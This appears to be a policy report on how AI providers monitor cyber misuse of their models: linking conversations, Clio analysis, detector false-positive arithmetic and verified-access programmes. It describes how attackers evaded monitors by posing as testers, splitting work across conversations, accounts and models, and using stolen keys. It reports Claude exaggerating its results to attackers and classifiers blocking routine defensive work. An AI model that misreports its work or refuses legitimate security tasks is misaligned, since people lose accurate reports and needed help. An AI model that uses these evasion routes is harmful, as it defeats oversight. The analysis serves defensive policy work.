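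Human reviewers take over when the automated systems raise a serious enough concern. At Anthropic, a reviewer started with the combined report. If it seemed to show a violation, the reviewer read the exchanges it cited and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample matters because the software had selected the cited exchanges to support its conclusion. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers see flagged conversations and records each access in a log they cannot alter, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

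Some systems have no such reviewer at the developer. OpenAI is introducing Private Safety Processing, in which software analyses related conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying text, for example to appeal, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

The response depends on what the monitor has found. If OpenAI's monitor for Astra flags an agent as possibly exceeding its authority, ChatGPT and Codex users may have to review the action before the agent continues, while a task running through the API stops. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, the monitor alerts staff who can halt the work, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic can warn a user, close an account or, for a security professional with extra hacking access, narrow or withdraw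 that access. It also publishes reports on serious misuse. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, even from customers with zero data retention.

### Two conversations that look harmless apart

In August 2026 OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of a danger that a check on single requests could miss, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

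Suppose the organisation is a hospital. On Monday, the user asks which flaws people have found in the hospital's booking software. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the user asks how remote-access programs work and which ones security tools usually detect. The table estimates how each request might fit Anthropic's categories for Fable 5.

| Record | What it shows | How it looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
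| Account and payment data | One paying customer | Ordinary |
| Volume and timing | Two short conversations, three days apart | Ordinary |
| Live check on Monday | A question about publicly known flaws | Benign or low risk |
| Live check on Thursday | A general question about remote access and detection | Probably benign, though close to the prohibited topic of evading detection |
| Both conversations together | Interest in one hospital's weaknesses, then in getting in and going unnoticed | Suspicious |
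| Human review of both | The exact wording and any stated purpose | Suspicious unless the user has permission |

The target appears only in Monday's conversation, and the means of breaking in appears only in Thursday's. A better classifier would not solve this, because each request lacks the information in the other conversation. Somebody has to connect the two. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately, so they would probably allow both requests.

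This is awkward for privacy. Nobody could have known on Monday that the first conversation would matter, so the provider has to keep harmless conversations in case a later one makes them significant. Keeping only what a classifier has flagged, as AWS does for most OpenAI models, might preserve neither conversation.

The joined record still does not prove an attack. The hospital's own security analyst might ask both questions while preparing its defences, and so might a tester hired to try to break in. Anthropic notes that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and whether they have authorization. A user's prompts may not reveal either, and a criminal can claim to be a tester, so reviewers may have the right records and still misjudge the case.

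A careful attacker could also make the records harder to connect. If the user asked Thursday's question from a second account, the provider would have to link the accounts through payment details, timing or similar wording. If the user asked another company's model instead, neither company would have all the records. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Clio* that monitors may miss misuse when a person spreads it across different models.

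### Finding offenders and measuring overall use

Besides looking for individual offenders, a provider can analyse its records to learn how people in general use a model, without identifying anyone. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio at Anthropic to do this, and used it to study a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.

Clio first has a model describe each conversation's topic while leaving out private details. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and uses these to group the conversations. A model then gives each group a title and summary. Clio discards groups that involve too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about weaknesses in these protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a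 group.

Clio is cheap to run and seems to sort conversations by topic well. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Clio assigned 94% of the 19,476 artificial conversations they created with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Web and mobile app development was the largest category among the real conversations, at more than 10%.

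Anthropic also uses Clio to find offenders. For these investigations, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts. In one investigation, Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic did not ban accounts solely for appearing in a Clio group, because the group might have included innocent users.

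OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This suggests that many users benefit, but the ratio does not measure how much damage the scammers did. A similar ratio for hacking would be even less reassuring, because one successful attack on a hospital could outweigh thousands of harmless security questions.

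Investigations of individual offenders are more informative than Clio for a policymaker who wants to know whether people are using a model for dangerous hacking. Serious attackers are probably rare, and Clio's privacy protections are designed to remove rare behaviour. If one attacker held ten conversations in a sample of a million, those would be 0.001% of the total, and a threshold of 50 would exclude them. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Their published figures also leave out business customers and API users, and much of the automated hacking would probably take place through the API.

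Published investigations show that some dangerous use exists and how serious it can be, but companies choose which cases to describe, so readers cannot work out how common it is. A policymaker would need to know the number and severity of confirmed cases and how much traffic the company examined. Ten cases found in a small sample would suggest a much higher rate of dangerous use than ten found in a thorough search of all traffic.

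Aggregate studies are better for judging the downsides of restrictions, such as how much ordinary security work a stricter classifier would interrupt. Clio helped Anthropic discover that its classifiers were wrongly flagging several groups of programming questions related to security and networking.

### Who could do the monitoring

The developer is the most obvious monitor because it can compare many customers and knows which tricks get past its own model. It also has commercial reasons to look less closely. Axios reported that Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and thought it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic has since exempted eligible companies from the rule for a limited time. Its *Covered Models* explains that the live classifiers still apply to those companies. Without stored conversations, though, Anthropic cannot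 go back and connect questions asked on different days.

A cloud company that hosts several developers' models could in principle notice a user who splits an attack between them, which no single developer can do. But hosts currently play a limited part in monitoring. Anthropic requires human review of automated alerts by default for security professionals who get extra hacking access, and Amazon Bedrock did not yet support such review in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic therefore offered this access on Bedrock only to customers already exempt from data retention. Google Cloud mainly passes information to Anthropic. Its customers have to accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region where they want the extra access.

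The customer often has context that the others lack. A hospital knows whether it asked its analyst to test the booking software, and its staff may already have permission to read the patient data in the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that uses this context, which the company is introducing in stages. Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns in a rolling window of traffic. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, and its staff receive the alerts, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs or the alerts.

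This arrangement should work well against a thief using the hospital's login, or an employee misusing it, because the hospital wants to catch both. It offers little protection if the customer is the attacker, since a criminal group posing as a security firm would be reviewing its own alerts. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, so keeping such groups out depends largely on how well it checks applicants. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is somewhat stronger against them, because OpenAI still receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on the account even if the customer does nothing.

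A public body would have no sales to protect, and it could combine reports from several companies with crime reports and intelligence. It could also do the most harm to civil liberties if it routinely read people's prompts. Researchers at the US government's CAISI have tested Fable 5's safeguards, and the government also helps Anthropic review organisations that apply for its highest level of hacking access, which is meant for testing systems such as power grids, according to Anthropic. Neither role shows officials what users do afterwards. If several developers sent a public body their confirmed cases, it might recognise one attacker moving between their models without reading everybody else's conversations. But it would still learn only about cases the developers had looked for and found.

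## Telling an attack from legitimate security work

Suppose a monitor has linked Monday's question about the hospital's booking software to Thursday's question about remote access. A reviewer still has to decide whether the user is attacking the hospital or protecting it. The second premise in the case for monitoring is that people and automated systems can recognise dangerous use in the records. Whether that holds depends on how often they get this decision right. The decision is difficult because attackers and defenders send many of the same requests, and defenders probably send far more of them.

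### The same request from a tester and an intruder

A security test usually differs from a break-in in that the system's owner has authorized it, often only for certain machines, dates and methods. Anthropic explains that the work it blocks on Fable 5 as high-risk dual use is risky because testers intend it to imitate a real attack. Even if a classifier put every request in the right category, the company would therefore still not know which ones to allow.

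A penetration tester is someone an organisation pays to break into its systems and report how. If a hospital hires one to test its booking software, the tester may ask a model for an exploit in exactly the words an intruder would use. The contract that distinguishes them is in the hospital's files. The tester could paste it into the prompt, but an intruder could paste in a forgery. The contract also limits which systems the tester may attack, and a reviewer can't see those limits. The booking server might connect to another company's billing system, and if the tester attacked that system without permission, the request would look like the next step of the same job.

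Researchers who study a product without its maker's consent are harder to classify. Someone who looks for flaws in a copy of the software on their own computer breaks into nobody's system, but an exploit they write might work against every other user. Anthropic agrees with the long-standing view among security experts that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, so its classifiers are meant to block only searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. This test does not depend on permission, because Anthropic can estimate how much an answer would add to an attacker's abilities without knowing who is asking. However, the researchers it blocks may be the ones closest to an important discovery.

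Some researchers have partial permission. In July 2026 a team from the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. According to *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* in Tom's Hardware, the team found an outdated image-processing library on OpenAI's community forum and asked Claude Opus 5 to write an exploit for it. Anthropic had approved the team to use Claude with fewer hacking restrictions. From the forum they reached some employees' ChatGPT accounts and then the company's private code. They stopped there and reported the flaws, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Claude wrote the exploit, but the team carried out the later steps by hand. Anthropic's records could have looked much the same if the user had been a thief, because the researchers showed their good faith in what they did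 after Claude had finished.

Attackers exploit the difficulty of telling an attack from legitimate security work. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

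A real professional record does not prove that a user's work is legitimate either. Anthropic's newest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. It also describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose members included a university student who had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. Checking who users are gives reviewers some of the missing context, but either of these people might have passed a basic check.

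### How many alerts would be right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The share of its alerts that are right is:

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here a session is one continuous exchange with the model, p is the share of sessions that are malicious, and 1 − p is the share that are legitimate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags. The top of the fraction represents correct alerts, and the bottom represents all alerts, both correct and false.

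Suppose a provider handles a million security-related sessions a week, 100 of them are malicious, its detector catches 90 of those, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert. Then p is 0.0001 and TPR is 0.9. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the false positive rate.

| | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious sessions flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate sessions flagged | 9,999 | About 100 |
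| Share of alerts that are right | About 0.9% | About 47% |
| Review time per week | About 1,680 hours | About 32 hours |

If the detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate sessions, the provider would need about 42 full-time reviewers, who would see 111 false alerts for every real one and might easily get used to dismissing alerts. At 0.01%, one person could do the work, and nearly half the alerts would be real. The detector catches the same 90 attacks in both cases. Blocking flagged sessions automatically would save the reviewers' time but interrupt almost 10,000 legitimate users at the higher rate. The ten attacks the detector missed would still go ahead.

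A provider can also raise the share of alerts that are correct by running the detector only on a riskier group of sessions. If an earlier check selected sessions of which one in 100 was malicious, the detector with a false positive rate of 1% would be right in about 48% of its alerts. Without the earlier check, its false positive rate would have to be a hundred times lower to do as well. The earlier check helps only if it and the detector make different mistakes. Two classifiers that both read the text of a request might both mistake a penetration tester for an intruder, whereas a check on payment details or the user's employer would add new information.

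The average rate also doesn't show who gets the false alerts. Testers would probably get far more than their share, because their work resembles an attack every day, while a web designer's rarely does. Even if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate sessions at random, a tester with 100 sessions would have a 63% chance of at least one false alert.

Repetition helps the monitor against real attackers too. A detector that caught only 5% of malicious sessions would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such sessions, if its misses were independent. A long campaign from one account is therefore much easier to notice than a single request. Spreading the work over many accounts lowers the chance of detection.

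### What developers have measured

An outsider would need both error rates for hacking requests to apply the formula to a real system. In its account of the Fable 5 classifiers, Anthropic gives neither rate, but says it made the safety margin wider than for earlier models and expected more false positives as a result.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of trick prompts about hacking in a test. A monitor's true positive rate, the share of attackers it spots among real customers, could be much higher or lower. Interpreting the 91.5% also requires the refusal rate for legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both avoiding unnecessary refusals and handling unsafe requests, but its overview of the model's safety gives no numbers for this and doesn't separate hacking from other subjects.

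After its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards it was then using for customers would have prevented the attack, and it believes they would have. This is some evidence that the safeguards can recognise a serious attack by an AI agent, though it comes from one incident whose details OpenAI already knew.

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards pass fewer than 5% of all sessions to a weaker model, according to CSO, a publication for security executives. The 5% covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking, and the total includes everyone who uses Claude for something unrelated. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of security sessions are rerouted, which is what a security team needs to know. If one session in 25 concerned security, the classifiers could reroute all of them and the overall figure could still be under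 5%.

### Defenders who were blocked by mistake

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that during his first tests of Fable 5, the safeguards moved routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic counts incident response as benign use, so these look like false positives by the company's own definition. Lee was one user testing a new product, and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers, but his account suggests that the early system reacted more to the subject of security than to signs of danger.

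Other defenders have been less troubled. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026) reported that users of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 found that the safeguards hindered defensive work but did not meaningfully prevent it. One of the firms interviewed, Cato Networks, belonged to OpenAI's programme for trusted security users, so it may have met fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer. Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx objected to a rule that let users scan files on their own machines but not code stored on services such as GitHub. His company works with thousands of organisations whose code is spread across the internet. A better classifier would not help him, because the rule bars scanning code stored on those services whatever the user intends.

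OpenAI expected such problems with Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. It also warned that its monitors might interrupt long-running agents, or work with no obvious connection to security.

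The harm from a false positive depends on how the provider responds. Lee still got an answer, from a weaker model. A paused task may need only a click to continue, but closing a hospital's account during a break-in could leave its staff without a tool they were using to stop the attack. It therefore makes sense to accept many false positives for mild responses and very few for account bans. Providers can more easily justify a ban if a person has read the evidence, but their staff can review only a limited number of alerts.

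### What monitoring has caught

Despite these difficulties, developers have found serious attackers. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. The operators had convinced Claude that they were testers, but Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than a person could type. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

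By then the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified victims where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It has not published the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The logs were also partly unreliable because Claude's reports to the operators were often exaggerated, for example with claims to have obtained passwords that did not work. Investigators had to confirm which break-ins had happened to avoid overestimating the damage.

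Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes the targets and damage in detail, but for the hacking cases it does not disclose what first drew the company's attention or how long detection took. The last column below gives the few clues about duration. The API keys mentioned there are codes that let software use a customer's account.

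| Operation | Organisations targeted | What had already happened | Clues to duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | The group had taken email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records | None |
| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | No total given | They had taken over a terabyte of data from one technology provider and data on about 200 customers of another company | They used one stolen API key for about three weeks |
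| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | The group had taken student data and citizens' records, and had found unknown flaws in a security product | One search for flaws ran for at least a month |
| Russian-speaking thief who turned to AI companies | About 30 AI companies in one campaign | The thief had stolen API keys from an AI vendor | The campaign lasted about four days |
| French-speaking political hacker | 42 | The hacker had got inside at least 14, and had taken about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | The hacker used stolen API keys for a month |

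In every row, the attackers had done real damage before Anthropic stopped them, though its monitoring may have spared later victims. Stolen keys help explain the delay in two of the cases, because the provider sees the attacker's traffic under a legitimate customer's name. The key's owner might notice an unexpected bill before the provider notices the attack.

Attacks can also be too fast for human review. ShinyHunters affiliates needed only hours to get from first access to bulk theft at one software company. Another attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out the theft of thousands of passwords and similar credentials in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an account of Google's September threat report. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the case. A reviewer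 who looked at an alert the next morning would have been too late to stop the theft. To prevent an attack that fast, an automated system has to interrupt it, and the provider has to accept more false positives.

Google has also caught users earlier. Help Net Security reported that a Chinese espionage group was using Google's Gemini model to design a system for automated break-ins, and that Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved while the group was still trying to build it. There were no known victims. A developer has the best chance of stopping an attack before it harms anyone when attackers use the model to prepare, because planning and programming leave records before anyone breaks in.

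Google also uncovered a planned attack through ordinary security research rather than by monitoring its own model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once, and Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. The company did not believe that they had used Gemini, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

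The newest of these reports, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), appeared on November 16 and covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reported that attackers now use AI agents to compare software before and after an update, work out which flaw the update repaired, and write and test an exploit before users have installed the update. One such system, which Google linked to activity against French media, entertainment and education websites, ran without human involvement. In September, the same Google team had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Defenders also routinely compare two versions of a program, so a monitor would find it hard to tell whether the early steps belonged to an attack or to legitimate work.

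Two of the hacking cases OpenAI has published are from October 2025, and in both, evidence from outside the users' conversations with the AI helped show what they were doing. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that Russian-speaking criminals were apparently using to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords. OpenAI connected the users to criminal groups partly because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In the other case, OpenAI linked a group of accounts to known phishing campaigns that fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. Someone had reportedly used the email address behind one account to send phishing messages.

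OpenAI's 2026 reports give more space to misuse other than hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, mostly describes scams and covert political influence. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reported that in October the company banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Iranian one had already placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives a rare starting date, though the case was an attempt to copy the company's models, not a hack. OpenAI observed the earliest activity in the first week of July and published the case on September 30, so detection took less than three months.

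### The cases nobody counts

All these reports describe only misuse that somebody detected. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. The group is large enough to show how known attackers use AI, but it can't show how many attackers Anthropic missed. It also leaves out some of those the company caught, because Anthropic selected only accounts for which it had enough detail, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). Anthropic also warns that its September report covers its most notable cases, which are not typical of misuse.

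A finding of no attacks is uncertain in the same way. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in the period up to August 2026, and it points out that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful work. The safeguards may well have driven attackers to weaker models. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two months of that period, and skilled attackers might have escaped notice.

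Measuring what the detector misses by checking a sample of unflagged traffic would take a lot of reviewing. In the worked example with a false positive rate of 1%, ten malicious sessions remain among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read roughly 99,000 sessions on average to find one, and they might not recognise it. They would also see only the activity on one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the people OpenAI caught were increasingly using several companies' models, and Google found a Chinese espionage group that was using Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex.

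The second premise is therefore true of some dangerous use, especially long campaigns that generate a lot of traffic from accounts the provider can connect. It is much weaker for a short attack or a careful user with a believable story, and no published detection rate shows what share of dangerous use either group represents. Better classifiers would reduce false alerts, but the provider would still need information from outside the conversation to know whether the hospital had agreed to the test.

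## Identity checks and restricted access: who is let in and who is shut out

When prompts alone do not show whether a user is a tester or an intruder, the provider can ask for evidence before the work starts. Under verified access, the provider checks who a user is and what they plan to do before giving them access to more of a model's capabilities. These checks and monitoring work better together. A reviewer who knows that an account belongs to a testing firm can interpret its requests more easily, and a provider that monitors approved users can remove those who lied to get in.

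Checks also shut people out. The third premise in the case for monitoring is that the resulting loss of access, privacy and liberty is acceptable. For access, that depends mainly on who fails these checks and why.

### What a confirmed identity adds to the records

An anonymous account might contain clear evidence that somebody wrote an exploit for the hospital's booking software, yet lead investigators only to a throwaway email address. A verified account leads to a person or company that can answer questions and has something to lose. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for organisations with extra hacking access, makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved logins and keys. If a breach of the contract leads to claims against OpenAI, the customer has to cover them, without the usual limit on its liability. A security firm that signs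 this contract therefore has a strong reason to supervise its staff.

Applicants also describe their work, so reviewers can compare the records with that description. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September approval letter, lifted the default block on basic penetration testing and bug bounty work for one customer, but only for the uses the customer had described. The approval was subject to "ongoing monitoring", and Anthropic could narrow or withdraw it if the customer went beyond those uses. If a hospital had applied to test its own booking software and its account was then used to attack another company's billing system, a reviewer would have grounds to step in.

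In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares the programme to banks' "know your customer" checks, in which a bank learns a customer's normal activity so that it can spot unusual activity. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic is acting out of concern for safety or to avoid liability for break-ins that its models speed up.

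A reviewer can know who the customer is without knowing whether a particular test is legitimate. Applicants write their own descriptions of what they do, and these cover a kind of work rather than a single job. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A reviewer cannot tell from that general promise whether a hospital, for example, approved the test under review.

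Identity checks also make it harder to come back after a ban. A banned user can get a new email address in minutes, but a second passport is much harder to get. When OpenAI introduced checks for organisations in 2025, it restricted the use of one person's ID for several organisations, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). A criminal group can still have a different member apply, so the check slows a lone offender more than a group.

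Verifying some users can also make alerts about the rest more useful. In the earlier worked example with a false positive rate of 1%, a detector raised 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones a week. Suppose professional testers caused 8,000 of the false alerts, and the provider verifies those testers and monitors them separately. The detector would then raise about 2,090 alerts a week about the remaining users, of which 90 would be correct. The share of correct alerts would rise from 0.9% to about 4.3%. This assumes that no attacker is among the verified testers, which is optimistic.

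### Differential access

Advocates of differential access want developers to shape who gets advanced hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. In June 2025, eight months before OpenAI opened its programme, they set out three approaches. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, for example with discounts or early releases. They would manage access to riskier ones by checking users and giving different groups different levels of access. They would deny access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, such as a tool that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, and admit a few selected defenders.

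Whether a defender should get access depends on the model's abilities, how securely the defender can use it, and how much other people rely on that defender. The maker of a phone operating system would do well on the last two factors. A water utility may be just as important to the public but have hardly any security staff, so giving it direct access to a powerful model could do little good and create a new target for thieves.

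Under this proposal, a developer can require users of higher-risk models to opt in to enhanced monitoring as a condition of access. This could cover the volume and timing of requests, login attempts, the use of keys, and the prompts, answers and tool requests. Login data can expose a stolen account without disclosing what anyone wrote. The advocates concede that some defenders may not accept as much oversight as would be best for society. They also point out that developers have a commercial incentive to undercut each other by asking for less monitoring.

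Their main argument against simply withholding the models is that attackers may steal an advanced model or build their own. Defenders who had never used anything comparable would then be unprepared. This risk grows as other models catch up, so limiting access to a few approved users becomes harder to justify over time, even if it was sensible at first.

### What users have to prove and accept

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos models only to the partners it had chosen for Project Glasswing. Since October, every level of its Cyber Verification Program has included a Mythos model, so an independent researcher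 with a paid subscription can apply to use one.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Identity or business check, multi-factor login, keys that expire within seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Proof of expertise, background checks, devices that the organisation controls |
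| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The Red Team security controls and more, and a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws and repairs | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
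| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval, and a further approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test them. To get Red Team Access, an in-house team needs evidence of its employer's security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader and show professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or with an industry accreditation. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team decisions take longer.

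OpenAI's contract limits use to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" by the customer's own staff. It prohibits unauthorised access, theft of passwords or data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and helping organisations under sanctions. Customers may still analyse malware or plan a simulated attack, as long as they do not target live systems without permission or cause real harm. Government users accept a further ban on offensive operations, so an intelligence agency would break the contract by using this route to break into a foreign network. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference at every level, as well as any request with stated malicious intent.

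The rules on credentials are strict because one stolen login could let an outsider do everything the customer can. OpenAI's customers may not share or sell their access, and they must report suspected misuse immediately. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber can use it through the API only from internet addresses on an approved list. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys, even at its lowest level of access. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back under the limit.

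Both companies keep wide powers to punish breaches. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund, demand more documents or take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion". Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. These terms allow a fast response to an attack, but they give an innocent customer little protection because neither set includes a right to a hearing or a standard of proof.

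The companies differ in how much monitoring they make approved users accept. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, and human review of automated flags is the default. Its application form in April, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, but Anthropic now admits those that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's addendum has no separate clause on monitoring, but approval does not include zero data retention, so the ordinary abuse monitoring logs apply unless the customer has negotiated otherwise. OpenAI says a customer that has done so can still use GPT-6 Cyber through the API if it sets up Private Safety Processing.

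### Who is shut out

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. That is far more than the roughly 50 organisations that had Mythos Preview in April, though the models and levels of access differ. Neither company says on its programme pages how many applicants it has refused, so these figures do not show how many legitimate defenders still lack access.

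Independent researchers can get only the lower levels of access. At Anthropic, they can confirm a flaw but cannot do the exploit development reserved for Red Team Access. At OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards for Blue users, so individuals who want fewer refusals have to use weaker models. Access is limited in this way because lone researchers have no employer to run background checks, control devices or notice odd behaviour. But independent researchers find many flaws in open-source software that has no security team of its own, and advocates of differential access estimate that their community includes tens of thousands of skilled people.

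Small firms can qualify for more access, but meeting the requirements takes a larger share of their resources. A testing firm with no CVE credit or accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year, and it needs two testers with offensive security certificates and a recent report, contract or client reference. A self-employed tester with an excellent record might fail only because they work alone. A start-up that wants to build a security product faces another barrier, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model, and it can remove firms that serve customers without approval.

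People outside the United States face conditions that they cannot meet by improving their security. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access, which is a reasonable concern when a hostile government could order a company to cooperate. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

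Individuals need documents that the system can read. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries are accepted, but photocopies, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences are not. An applicant may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal. A researcher who is waiting for a replacement licence therefore needs another accepted document to get access, and one who will not give a photograph of their face to an unfamiliar company may be shut out.

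The checks can also reject people who have the right documents. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported failing many times with a South Korean identity card. The system then blocked the account from starting another check, even after the user had obtained an electronic passport. Another user, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, reported passing Anthropic's check instantly and then being refused by OpenAI. These are individual complaints and do not show how common the problem is. But OpenAI has confirmed an error that removed some approved individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had to apply again and were then found ineligible.

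OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision to refuse access or explain the checks behind it. The company may be keeping the criteria secret so that attackers can't learn how to pass, but an honest applicant cannot correct a mistake without knowing what it is. Letting applicants appeal to a person who can reverse the decision would reduce the harm to honest applicants without revealing more about the checks to attackers.

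OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to reach defenders who would struggle to qualify for access or pay for it. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States, with priority for groups such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. It also described tools that run Mythos in the background. Users cannot type requests to the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. They receive only a finished result, such as a list of suggested repairs.

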